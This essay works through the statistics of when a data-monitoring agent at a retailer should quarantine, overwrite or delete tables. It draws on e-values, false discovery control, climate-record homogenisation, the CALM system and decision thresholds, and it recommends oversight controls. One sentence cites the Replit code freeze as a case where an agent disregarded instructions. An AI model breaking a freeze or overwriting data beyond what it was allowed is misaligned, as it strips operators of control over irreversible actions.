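Tables in a business are rarely independent. If one import job feeds 40 of the retailer's tables and starts writing prices in cents, the agent may declare all 40. These count as 40 true discoveries in the FDR, though there is only one fault. They also make other tables easier to declare. Under e-d-BH, the 41st table's e-detector has to reach about 176,000 instead of 7.2 million, and a 5% FDR allows two healthy tables to be declared alongside the 40 broken ones.

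Correlation also makes false alarms occur together. If all 500 tables rose and fell together, a 5% FDR in a healthy system could mean 500 false declarations on one occasion in 20 and none on the others. The average would be within the limit, but the bad occasion could do serious damage. Robertson and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the share of false declarations ever passes a chosen level.

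The e-value form of Benjamini–Hochberg stays valid however the e-values depend on one another, but each e-detector must be valid for an agent that sees every stream. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an example in which one stream shows each reading of another stream one step early. For the retailer, this could be a staging table that receives each hour's rows an hour before the main table. An agent that reads both tables knows the main table's next result, so it can stop just before the evidence falls. This makes the bet unfair, though it would be fair for an agent that read only the main table.

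If the operator knows which job feeds which tables, the agent can test the jobs instead. It averages the e-detectors of the 40 tables, and K drops from 500 tables to perhaps 30 jobs. The threshold for a single job is then 432,000. A fault in only one of the 40 tables would be harder to find, because averaging dilutes it.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a rule that adds up all the e-detectors and raises an alarm when the sum reaches K/α. It often reacts sooner because it combines weak evidence from many tables, but it doesn't identify which tables are broken. An alarm could justify pausing an import or calling an engineer, but it is a poor reason to overwrite any particular table.

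### Choosing what to test after looking

So far the list of tests was fixed before the data arrived, but an agent that investigates a fall in sales chooses what to test after looking at the data. It breaks the orders down by country, device and hour, notices that mobile orders from Portugal look low, and tests that slice. If it looks at 1,000 independent slices of healthy data, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.1% or less. Correcting for the number of formal tests doesn't help if the agent ran only one, on a slice it picked by eye.

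He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured this effect in randomised experiments where the treatment did nothing. They gave eleven language models ten rounds each to revise their analysis after seeing its result. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcome, found a significant effect in 7.5%.

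Lock Before Reveal, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, requires the agent to fix its analysis of each batch of data before seeing that batch's outcomes. The agent may then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches. This lowered the false positive rate to 6.8%, about the same as without any search. Both rates are above 5%, so locking the analysis removed the false positives added by searching but did not fix whatever else was wrong with the intervals.

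Searching did far more harm in experiments by Madras, Wang and colleagues (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, 2026), who used language models to look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on fresh data, and applied the e-value form of Benjamini–Hochberg to the results. This lowered the FDR to about the 10% target but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%.

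For the retailer, fresh data means rows the agent hasn't seen. At noon, the agent could record the slice, the limit on healthy behaviour and the stake of its bet, then count only orders that arrive afterwards. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) proves that an agent can choose each new test based on the earlier ones and still multiply the resulting e-values, provided each e-value is valid given everything seen before.

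To avoid waiting for new orders, the operator could hide a random half of last week's data from the agent and test on it. This works only if the halves are independent. If one supplier's file has ten bad rows and five land in each half, the pattern will also appear in the hidden half even if it is a one-off, so the operator should split the data by file, not by row.

The agent must also limit how many slices it tests. If it may test up to 100 at an FDR of 10%, it needs an e-value of 1,000 to flag a single slice, or 200 each to flag five. These thresholds stay the same even if it tests only 20. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, bases the threshold on the number of slices actually tested. But it requires that the part of the agent that picks the next slice receive only a coarse grade of the evidence so far, and that the agent stop testing a slice once its evidence or its number of tests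 reaches a preset cap.

Instructing the agent is a weak way to enforce any of this, as the code freeze at Replit showed. A separate program could instead hold the unseen rows, accept a written description of the slice and return only the e-value. The agent could then explore the rest of the data freely.

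## Telling faulty data from a changed world

Suppose the retailer's agent follows all these rules and correctly raises an alarm that the average order value in one table has risen from $50 to $54. The agent now prepares to scale the new values back down. That repair is right only if a fault caused the rise. The agent must also identify when the fault began, or it will change sound records and miss faulty ones. Finally, it must determine the correct values, or estimate them well enough to make the table more accurate.

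The cause may be a change in measurement, such as the checkout starting to include delivery in the order total, or a processing fault, such as an import job dropping small orders. In both cases the table is inaccurate and needs repair. If customers are simply buying more, the records are correct and the agent should leave them alone, though it may need a new baseline or a retrained model.

If all three causes produce the same distribution of order values, no detector can separate them by watching that stream. The likelihood ratio between "the job drops small orders" and "customers buy more" stays at exactly 1. More data makes it more certain that something changed but doesn't help identify the cause. To identify it, the agent needs other information, such as payment records, the import job's log, or other tables that a real change would also affect.

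### Comparing a station with its neighbours

Climatologists have worked on this problem for decades. A weather station's record can jump because the climate changed, or because someone moved the station or replaced its thermometer. Removing the artificial jumps is called homogenisation, and the US agency NOAA does it automatically for stations around the world. *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes the algorithm, which relies on the assumption that weather affects a whole region, while a fault usually affects one station.

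1. For each station, the algorithm picks about 40 well-correlated neighbours and subtracts each neighbour's monthly temperatures from the station's own. Most of the shared weather cancels out.
2. It searches each series of differences for a break, meaning a date at which the average jumps.
3. It checks whether a slope would fit better than a jump.
4. It counts how many of each station's difference series break on the same date and blames the station with the highest count. It then subtracts those breaks from the neighbours' counts and repeats the process.
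5. It merges dates that probably refer to the same break.
6. It estimates the size of the jump from neighbours with no break of their own for two years on either side. If at least three estimates exist and they agree well enough, it corrects the record by their median.

To find a break in a series of n differences, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the algorithm calculates

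T = max over v of [v × (mean of the first v)² + (n − v) × (mean of the rest)²].

T is large when some date splits the series into a low part and a high part. The v that gives the maximum is the estimated date.

An older approach compares each station with the average of its neighbours and attributes every break to the station. Menne and Williams simulated sound stations whose five neighbours each had two breaks. The pairwise algorithm correctly found no breaks in the sound station 95% of the time, while the older approach never did. But the pairwise algorithm was less sensitive. When the station had two breaks and its neighbours had none, it got 44% right, compared with 55% for the older approach. An agent that compares one supplier's table with the average of all the others risks blaming that supplier for faults in the other tables.

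### Utqiaġvik, 2017

When NOAA staff processed the November 2017 temperatures, they found no data for Utqiaġvik (formerly Barrow), a town on Alaska's Arctic coast. Its data for the rest of 2017 and the last months of 2016 were also missing. NOAA's account, *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools*, explains that the homogenisation algorithm had retroactively flagged the last 16 months, which removed them from the monthly analysis.

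The thermometer was working properly. Sea ice near the town had retreated, and open water warms the air. Octobers in 2000–2017 were 7.8°F (4.3°C) warmer than in 1979–1999, while the first nine months of the year had warmed by only 1.9°F. The alarm had detected a real change in the station's readings relative to its neighbours'. Mistakenly treating that change as a fault made northern Alaska appear slightly cooler in the analysis than it was.

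A stricter threshold would probably only have postponed this. The NOAA account describes the test as already conservative, and evidence of a real, lasting change accumulates until it passes almost any threshold. The staff were suspicious because they remembered how warm the year had been. NOAA responded by making the next version of the test less likely to flag data north of 65°N, where stations are sparse and the climate is changing fast. That protects records of real warming, but it also makes station faults there harder to catch.

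The harm was limited because NOAA never alters the original observations and starts each month's analysis from them, a protection an agent loses if it overwrites its only copy.

Comparing a table with its neighbours can also miss a fault they share. If the import job that feeds 40 of the retailer's tables starts writing prices in cents, all 40 tables will still agree with one another.

### How often the algorithm finds false breaks

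Menne and Williams tested the algorithm on 1,000 groups of 21 simulated stations, each with 100 years of monthly data and an average of five artificial jumps. The algorithm found 67% of the jumps, and 6.8% of the breaks it declared were false. They then added gradual local faults to about 60% of the stations, like those that appear when a town grows up around a thermometer. The share of false breaks rose to 19.7%.

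The paper calls these figures false-alarm rates, but they measure the share of declared breaks that were false, as the false discovery rate does. They correspond to roughly one false break per 400 years of station data when the only faults were jumps, and one per 120 years when there were gradual faults as well. Some of the additional false breaks came from real gradual faults, when the algorithm mistook the start or end of a slope for a jump or treated a slope of two years or less as a jump.

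The true climate trend in these simulations was zero at every station, so no station could warm faster than its neighbours for a natural reason. The error at Utqiaġvik therefore couldn't occur in them, and the published rates don't include it.

In a later benchmark, described in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024) inserted the same breaks into temperatures from 17 climate models. After homogenisation, the typical error in a station's trend ranged from 0.15°C to 0.39°C per century, depending on the model. The error was larger where the differences between stations were more strongly autocorrelated, because the algorithm's threshold assumes independent readings. With a correlation of 0.3 from month to month, the threshold for a long series should be more than 1.7 times as high as for independent readings. Chan and colleagues built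 two versions of the algorithm that allow for autocorrelation, and both recovered the trends more accurately.

On average, the original algorithm corrected only 55% of the breaks it identified in this benchmark, mostly because it had too few sound neighbours to estimate the size of the jump. This is a good precedent for an agent, which can be confident that a fault exists without knowing enough to repair it.

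### Adjustments and station histories

Researchers know where the true breaks are in simulated data, but rarely in real records. The closest substitute is a station's written history of moves and new instruments. O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, collected such histories for 847 European stations in the current version of NOAA's dataset. Only 19% of the breaks detected by the homogenization algorithm fell within a year of a documented event, and 67% had no documented event within three years.

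O'Neill and colleagues also compared 1,812 successive releases of that version, most about a day apart. Of all the breaks that appeared in any release, 64% were present in less than a quarter of the releases and only 16% in more than three quarters. They concluded that many of the adjustments may have been spurious.

A break without a documented event may still be real, because station histories are incomplete, as the paper acknowledges. Outside the United States, NOAA runs the algorithm without them. A match can also be a coincidence. If a station has one documented event every 20 years, a date picked at random has about a 10% chance of falling within a year of one, so 19% is stronger evidence if the histories list fewer events.

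The percentages overstate the instability because they count a break that appeared in a handful of releases the same as one that appeared in all of them. A rough calculation from the paper's categories suggests that about half of the adjustments in any single release were stable. Small differences in dating also count as instability. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, 77% of releases contained a small warm jump in late 2012 or mid-2013, but on three different dates, which count as three unstable breaks. Even so, few operators would accept an agent's repairs if half of them depended on the day it ran.

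The most telling case is one station, Valentia Observatory in Ireland, which three of the same researchers had examined earlier. Side-by-side measurements showed that a move in 2001 had lowered its readings by 0.3°C. The algorithm missed the move in all five releases they checked, and none of the breaks it flagged matched any of the four documented events.

The best evidence for the algorithm predates this criticism. *Evaluating the impact of Historical Climate Network homogenization* (2016), by Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues including Menne and Williams, compared ordinary US stations with nearby stations of the Climate Reference Network, which NOAA placed in undisturbed locations. The adjustments made the ordinary records much more similar to the reference records. Hausfather and colleagues also cite tests on synthetic data, in which the adjustments generally removed local and regional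 biases well, whether warm or cold.

Both sets of findings can be right. Two different sets of jumps may approximate the same station's history about equally well, and errors at individual stations partly cancel in a regional average. Menne and Williams (2005) had already written that doubts about undocumented breaks matter most to someone interested in only one or a few series. The retailer's agent is in that position, because undercharging one customer does not make up for overcharging another.

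The agent has better records to check against than most climatologists have. Companies log software releases, import runs and changes of supplier, often to the second. An operator could require a matching log entry before the agent overwrites any data, and otherwise allow it only to quarantine the data.

### Drift that harms a model

Data tables often feed a model, such as one that predicts tomorrow's demand for each product. Much of the drift in the model's inputs is harmless. If more customers start ordering by phone, the inputs change, but the predictions may be as accurate as before. An agent that retrains the model after every shift performs many unnecessary write actions.

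Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the model's loss instead, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. Before launch, the operator tests the model on fresh data and calculates an upper bound U on its average loss. The operator also picks a tolerance ε, the largest increase that isn't worth acting on. After launch, the agent keeps updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss, using a method that stays valid however often it looks. It raises an alarm when

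Lₜ > U + ε.

Suppose U has at most a 1% chance of being too low, and Lₜ has at most a 5% chance of ever being too high. Then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 6%. An alarm counts as false here if the loss has stayed within the tolerance, even if the inputs have changed completely.

The same test can be run as a bet against a limit. Suppose each prediction is either right or wrong, U is 11% and ε is 4 percentage points. The agent bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 15%. Its ticket pays $2 for a wrong prediction and about $0.82 for a right one, and it raises an alarm when its money reaches $20. If the error rate is 30% from the start, the alarm comes after about 45 predictions on average. As before, a long-running monitor needs the restarts of an e-detector.

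A loss alarm is a good reason to examine a model but a poor reason to edit a table, because harmful drift and faulty data are different things. When customers' tastes change, the loss may rise although every record is correct, and the right response is to retrain. When prices mistakenly arrive in cents in a column the model barely uses, its loss stays flat while every invoice based on that column is wrong. If a fault did cause the loss to rise, retraining before repairing the data would fit the model to the faulty data.

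The test also requires the true outcomes. The retailer learns tomorrow's demand in a day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a customer repays. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces the true error with an estimate from a second model, trained to predict the first model's errors. This works only if the second model's estimates stay accurate after the shift. If customers who look the same on paper start behaving differently, the inputs don't change, and no method that uses only inputs can detect the shift.

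### Dating the change

Once the agent has established a fault, the fault's start time determines how many records the agent corrects. In the earlier example of ten hourly order values, CUSUM correctly estimated that the fault began in hour 6. To measure how certain that estimate is, the agent can multiply the likelihood ratios from each possible starting hour up to the alarm.

| First faulty hour | Product of likelihood ratios | Share of total |
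|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 15% |
| 4 | 11.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 27.1 | 21% |
| 6 | 36.6 | 28% |
| 7 | 12.2 | 9% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 8% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2% |

The products add up to 132.1, the Shiryaev–Roberts score at the alarm. If the fault began in one of these hours, and each was equally probable beforehand, then each hour's share of the total is the probability that the fault began in that hour. The best single estimate of the starting hour then has only a 28% chance of being right.

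The agent can allow for this by using different start times for different actions. If it quarantines everything from hour 2 onwards, it has about a 97% chance of catching all the faulty hours. If it overwrites only from hour 8 onwards, there is about a 96% chance that every hour it changes was faulty. At 100 orders an hour, it would quarantine 900 records and overwrite 300 of them. The other 600 can stay in quarantine until someone finds better evidence.

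Larger shifts are easier to date. Menne and Williams showed this with 10,000 simulated series, each with a jump at a known position. Their algorithm bases the margin of error for a date on the size of the jump. As a rule of thumb, halving the shift roughly quadruples the range of plausible dates. Some faults leave no doubt about the date. For example, a switch from dollars to cents multiplies prices by a hundred and is visible in the first affected row.

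If a documented event falls within the margin, the algorithm uses the event's date. Otherwise it uses the date on which most of the difference series agree. An agent could do the same with a log of software releases, but only if the margin is short compared with the time between releases. At a company that releases new code every day, any two-day margin contains a release, whether or not that release caused the fault.

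### CALM

Most monitoring systems leave these judgements to people. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software does most of the detecting, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

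*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether to keep an unusual value. The system, developed at Google, predicts each stream with a forecasting model called TimesFM and flags values far outside the predicted range. It then gives the language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the flagged value, the forecast, the readings on either side, and their averages and standard deviations. If too few later readings exist, the system waits for more. The language model outputs KEEP if the value belongs to a lasting shift and REMOVE if it was a passing event.

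Both answers lead to write actions. After KEEP, the system adds the value to a batch of data used to retrain the forecasting model. After REMOVE, it replaces the value with the forecast. Four cases from the retailer show that how long a change lasts doesn't determine whether the data are faulty.

| Case | Correct answer under CALM's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One file has prices in cents | REMOVE | The forecast replaces a wrong value |
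| A supplier switches to cents for good | KEEP | The model learns wrong prices |
| A one-hour sale triples orders | REMOVE | The forecast replaces a true value |
| The retailer raises its prices | KEEP | The model learns the new prices |

A language model that always applied the rule correctly would still do harm in two of the four cases. A better model wouldn't help much, because the prompt describes only the stream and includes no sales calendar, supplier notice or second table that the model could use to tell a fault from a real event.

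Devireddy and Huang illustrate the judge with a server whose processor use jumps from about 30% to 95% and then settles near 60%. The language model outputs KEEP, with the explanation that the average has shifted. The prompt already included the averages before and after the jump, 30.15 and 60.88, so a one-line rule comparing them would have given the same answer. KEEP also sends the 95% reading to the training data, although it fits neither level.

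In the main evaluation, the system retrained the forecasting model on the first 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal reading, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ROC AUC improved on most datasets, though the paper gives the count as 33 in one place and 45 in another. The largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.85, and the largest loss was from 0.92 to 0.69.

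In these results, the whole system often beats a forecasting model that never retrains, but the paper doesn't compare it with retraining on all the data or with a simple rule for choosing what to keep, so we can't tell whether the language model contributed anything. ROC AUC averages over all thresholds, so it gives no false alarm rate for the threshold the system uses. The paper doesn't report how many KEEP and REMOVE answers were right, or how far the substituted forecasts were from the true values. Researchers could measure both fairly easily by inserting known faults and known real events into healthy streams, much as Menne and Williams inserted jumps into simulated temperatures, and counting how many true values the system overwrites.

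## When an alarm justifies a write: costs, base rates and waiting

CALM acts on only a KEEP or REMOVE decision. To judge whether a write is worth the risk, an operator also needs the probability that the data are faulty and an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost threshold

Suppose the agent can either correct a table or leave it alone, and let P be the probability that the table is faulty. Compared with leaving it alone, a correction gains B if the table is faulty and loses C if it is healthy. The expected gain from writing is

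P × B − (1 − P) × C,

which is positive when

P > C / (B + C).

The odds of a fault must exceed C/B. If a right deletion saves the retailer $100 and a wrong one costs $5,000, the agent should delete only when the odds are better than 50 to 1, which means P is above about 98%.

Doctors have used this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* describes their version, which compares the expected utilities of treating and not treating. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general form for software that classifies cases, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost.

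### Why the ARL doesn't give the probability

The ARL describes a monitor's behavior when nothing has changed, so it doesn't measure how probable a fault is. Suppose each table develops a fault once in 20,000 hours on average, and its monitor has an ARL of 10,000 hourly checks. Over 20,000 hours, the monitor raises about one true alarm and two false ones, so about a third of its alarms are true. An agent that deleted data after every alarm would lose $10,000 for every $100 it gained.

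If F is the average number of checks between faults, the odds that an alarm is true are ARL/F. Writing therefore pays when

ARL > F × C / B.

For the deletion, that is 20,000 × 50, or 1,000,000 hours. This is the break-even point, because over a million hours 50 correct deletions gain $5,000 in total and one wrong deletion loses the same amount.

The calculation treats every true alarm as a fault, which makes a write look safer than it is. If customers change their behaviour as often as faults occur, only a quarter of alarms at an ARL of 10,000 come from faults, and no ARL can raise that share above half. Reaching a 98% share using the stream alone would require faults to be 50 times as common as real changes. In most businesses, real changes are probably more common than faults, so a deletion needs evidence from outside the stream.

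The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every fault, that it restarts at once, that the repair is correct and that all faults do equal damage. The last assumption may make the agent too cautious, because large faults tend to produce the strongest evidence and do the most damage.

### Waiting or checking again

An agent with too little evidence to justify a write can keep watching. If the average has shifted by one standard deviation, the odds in favor of a shift rise from 1:2 to 50:1 in about nine more hourly readings. If the table is healthy, the odds typically fall at the same rate.

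In the sequential test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, an analyst decides after each observation whether to accept one of two hypotheses or collect more data. Johnson and colleagues explain that this test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates.

The agent can also buy a second check, such as a comparison with payment records. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms one healthy table in 200. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.005 = 180, which takes them from 1 to 2 up to 90 to 1, enough for a deletion. A negative result lowers them to about 1 to 20. With the costs above, the expected gain per alarm is

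(1/3 × 0.9 × $100) − (2/3 × 0.005 × $5,000) ≈ $13.

The check is therefore worth running if it costs less than $13, which probably covers a database query but not much of an engineer's time.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to cover such checks. If the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", the doctor rules out the disease without testing, and if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without testing. If the retailer's check were free, these thresholds would be about 22% and 99.8%, and outside that range the result would not change the decision.

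Multiplying the odds by 180 is valid only if the check and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. An agent that rereads the table through the same broken query the monitor used will get the same wrong answer, which adds almost no evidence about whether the alarm is real.

### Shiryaev's rule

Shiryaev's Bayesian formulation of 1963 builds the fault rate into the detector. It assumes that a healthy table has the same probability p of breaking in every hour. Johnson and colleagues point out that this is the least committal assumption for someone who knows only the average time to a fault. After each reading, the agent updates the odds φ that a fault has already begun:

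φₙ = (φₙ₋₁ + p) × Λₙ / (1 − p),

where Λₙ is the likelihood ratio for the new reading, as before. The agent raises an alarm when the probability of a fault, φ/(1 + φ), reaches 1 − α. This keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most α, and a rule of this form has the shortest average delay for whatever false alarm probability it achieves.

When p is small, φ is close to p times the Shiryaev–Roberts score. In the earlier example of ten hourly order values, the score was 132.1 at the alarm. If faults occur once in 20,000 hours, the odds of a fault were then 1 to 151, a probability of about 0.7%. The fault was real, but ten readings were far too few to establish it. Odds of 50 to 1 require a score of 1,000,000, which would take about 18 more hours to reach.

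The operator can also derive the threshold from the costs of delay and error. Suppose a wrong write costs C and each hour of undetected bad data costs D. With I as the average evidence per observation, the average cost per hour is roughly

C / ARL + (D / F) × log(ARL) / I,

which is lowest when

ARL = F × I × C / D.

If a wrong write does as much harm as 100 hours of bad data, the best ARL for a shift of one standard deviation (I = 0.5) is again 1,000,000. If bad data do harm ten times as fast, the best ARL drops to 100,000. At the original rate of harm, the best ARL for a shift of half a standard deviation is 250,000, because waiting for more evidence of a small shift does more harm.

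The Bayesian approach also lets p change with circumstances. If one software release in 100 breaks a particular table, then just after a release the odds start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 20,000, and the agent reaches 50 to 1 roughly ten hours sooner.

The odds are only as accurate as the assumed fault rate. If faults really occur once in 200,000 hours, an agent that calculates a 98% chance of a fault should have calculated 83%, and about one in six of its deletions will be wrong. The retailer can estimate an overall rate, since 500 tables would have about 220 faults a year. But a single table has less than one fault every two years, too few to estimate its own rate, and the count omits unnoticed faults.

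### Deciding without a fault rate

Grünwald's *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the fault rate. The operator sets ℓ, the largest expected loss they will accept when the data is healthy. The agent calculates an e-value S and takes the most drastic action whose loss on healthy data is at most S × ℓ. Since S averages at most 1 on healthy data, the expected loss is then at most ℓ.

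Grünwald's example is a vaccine that may not work. Vaccinating everyone over 60 for nothing costs 20ℓ, everyone over 40 costs 100ℓ, and the whole population costs 500ℓ. The three programmes therefore need e-values of 20, 100 and 500. It is tempting to do the same with p-values, using cutoffs of 5%, 1% and 0.2%, but the expected loss with a useless vaccine is then

4% × 20ℓ + 0.8% × 100ℓ + 0.2% × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ.

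With more levels of action, it can grow without limit.

The e-value guarantee also holds if the decision-maker learns the stakes after seeing the data, because the proof doesn't depend on when the stakes become known. An agent may find out only after an alarm that a table feeds tonight's invoices, or it may consider deletion only when the data look terrible. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that p-values are safe for a yes-or-no decision with fixed stakes, but lose their guarantee when there are more than two options or the stakes depend on the data. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in clinical trials, where the bar for approving a second treatment may be higher than for the first.

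Grünwald's guarantee covers one decision, but a monitoring agent decides every hour. An e-detector M extends the guarantee to repeated decisions. On healthy data, the expected value of M when the agent stops is at most the expected number of checks. So if the agent takes only actions whose loss on healthy data is at most M × ℓ, its expected loss on that data is at most ℓ per check.

With ℓ set to half a cent, a $5,000 deletion needs an e-detector value of 1,000,000. This matches the Bayesian figure because half a cent is $100/20,000, the average gain per check from correct deletions. Setting ℓ so that writes break even therefore requires the fault rate. An operator can instead set ℓ to whatever loss the company can afford without knowing the fault rate, but then has no assurance that the writes do more good than harm.

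### Objections from both sides

A Bayesian can object that an e-value is not the probability of anything. Grünwald agrees that it would be wrong to read an e-value of 50 as a 2% chance of error. Suppose the agent ran a fresh test on every table each hour and acted on any e-value of 50 or more. Up to one in 50 healthy tables could reach that threshold each hour, so the agent could wrongly change as many as 400 healthy tables for each new fault.

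E-values also depend on how the analyst chooses to bet, so two analysts can get different e-values from the same data. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, accept this criticism but reply that p-values and Bayesian priors involve similar choices. They also warn that a small e-value need not be evidence that the data are sound, since a cautious bet gives an e-value near 1 whatever the data. An agent therefore shouldn't release quarantined records just because its e-value is low. To release them, it needs a separate bet against the claim that the data are still faulty.

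Another objection is that a limit on expected loss permits rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of only $1. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) concede that it is reasonable to be sceptical about replacing error probabilities with expected losses, but they defend the change, partly by arguing that decision theory has always worked with expected losses. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) criticises Grünwald's framework for leaving out reasonable rules that don't use e-values in the usual sense.

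Grünwald's e-value interval for the average of normally distributed data is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard 95% interval, so it needs nearly twice as many observations to reach the same precision.

Defenders of e-values reply that Bayesian guarantees depend on the prior. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues show that a Bayesian can also learn the stakes late, by minimising the expected loss under whatever stakes apply. But this is optimal only on average over the prior. Grünwald constructs a case with a standard flat prior in which the Bayesian calculation gives an expected loss of 1, while the real expected loss is infinite because the stakes depend on the data. In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) argues that badly chosen e-values make the bounds "loose rather than wrong". This is true of a bad bet, but a wrong limit on healthy behaviour still breaks the guarantee, as the nightly payment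 failures showed.

The Bayesian rule seems better for quarantines because people review the quarantined records, so the retailer soon learns how often the agent is wrong and can correct p. Deletion provides much less feedback because it may destroy the evidence of a mistake, so an operator has good reason to require that deletions pass both tests.

### Thresholds for quarantine, overwriting and deletion

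Agents usually have more than two options, and each should be compared with the next milder one. The gains and losses in the table below are invented and are relative to doing nothing. The overwrite keeps a copy of the original values so that someone can undo it.

| Action | Gain if faulty | Loss if healthy | Odds needed | Probability needed | Shiryaev–Roberts score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | $80 | $8 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 2,000 |
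| Reversible overwrite | $96 | $40 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 40,000 |
| Deletion | $100 | $5,000 | 1,240 to 1 | 99.92% | 24.8 million |

Overwriting gains $16 more than a quarantine if the table is faulty and loses $32 more if it is healthy, so it needs odds of at least 2 to 1 that the table is faulty. Deletion gains only $4 more than overwriting if the table is faulty and loses $4,960 more if it is healthy. The probability of a fault needed to justify deletion therefore rises to 99.92%, from 98% when the only alternative was doing nothing.

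For a shift of one standard deviation, the overwrite would come about six hours after the quarantine, and the deletion about 13 hours after that. The wait for deletion is short, but no model of business data is accurate enough to justify a probability of 99.92%. If even one real change in 1,000 is legitimate, the stream alone can never provide enough evidence for deletion, so the agent should leave that decision to a person.

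Grünwald's rule, with ℓ at half a cent, gives thresholds of 1,600, 8,000 and 1,000,000. It is more lenient about overwriting and deletion because it depends only on the loss on healthy data, not on whether the stronger action adds any benefit.

### When bad data are already in use

Doing nothing can also be harmful. Doctors may treat suspected malaria at a low probability because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. The probability that justifies treatment can also change for the same patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

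Suppose an alarm at 5 p.m. concerns the retailer's stock counts, which another program will use at midnight to order goods. As before, the probability of a fault is one third. If the counts are faulty, the orders will waste $4,000. Quarantining the counts would stop the orders, and late deliveries would cost $400. Overwriting them with yesterday's counts would let the orders go ahead with small errors, costing $100 if today's counts are faulty and $200 if they are healthy. Deleting them would also stop the orders, and would destroy $5,000 worth of data if the counts are healthy.

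| Action | Gain if faulty | Loss if healthy | Probability needed to beat doing nothing | Expected gain now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | $3,600 | $400 | 10% | $933 |
| Reversible overwrite | $3,900 | $200 | 5% | $1,167 |
| Deletion | $3,600 | $5,400 | 60% | −$2,400 |

The agent should be willing to overwrite the data even though the alarm is probably false. Overwriting is also better than quarantining the data, however likely the alarm is to be true, because a quarantine is no longer the mild option when another program needs the data.

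Deletion protects tonight's orders no better than a quarantine does, so no probability justifies it. The 60% threshold for deletion is misleading because it comes from comparing deletion only with doing nothing. Urgency has lowered that threshold from 98%, so an agent that made only this comparison would delete at 70%.

The agent also has no reason to act at 5 p.m., because the counts do no harm before midnight. Six more hourly readings would typically raise the odds of a fault to about 10 to 1 if there is a one-standard-deviation shift, or lower them to about 1 to 40 if the table is healthy. At 1 to 40, the probability is about 2%, and the agent should leave the counts alone. If the ordering program ran every few minutes, the agent should overwrite the counts at once and investigate afterwards.

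Grünwald's rule is harder to apply here. With an e-detector at 10,000 and ℓ at half a cent, the agent may risk only $50, so it can't take any of the three actions. The rule accounts for the harm of doing nothing only through ℓ, which Grünwald suggests setting to the cost of not acting when one should have. That cost is now $4,000 instead of $100, which raises ℓ to 20 cents per check and the permitted loss to $2,000. The agent may then quarantine or overwrite, but still not delete. The operator must set ℓ without looking at the data, so they can't raise it in response to an alarm that looks urgent. They therefore have to record in advance which programs use each table and what bad data would cost them.

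## Staging, checking and undoing a write

The operator also has to know in advance how much harm a wrong write would do, which depends mostly on whether someone can undo it in time. Calling a write "reversible" is too vague, because someone can restore a table's old values after invoices based on the wrong ones have already gone out.

### Reversible until when, and for whom

A precise definition of a reversible write states what someone can restore, until when, and which people or programs may use the wrong values before then. Suppose the retailer's agent overwrites an orders table and keeps the old version for a week. Someone can restore the table during that week, but the revenue report that another program computed from it overnight has to be corrected separately.

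The expected loss from a wrong write is roughly

cost of restoring + (harm per hour × hours until someone notices) + (chance that nobody notices in time × value of the data).

In the earlier comparison of quarantine, overwriting and deletion, wrongly overwriting a healthy table cost $40 if the agent kept a copy. That figure could be the sum of three expected costs. Restoring the table takes $10 of someone's time. Until someone notices the mistake, it costs $0.40 an hour through the programs that read the table, which comes to $12 over the average of 30 hours. If the chance of noticing is the same in every hour, there is a 0.37% chance that nobody notices within the week and data worth $5,000 are lost, which adds about $18.

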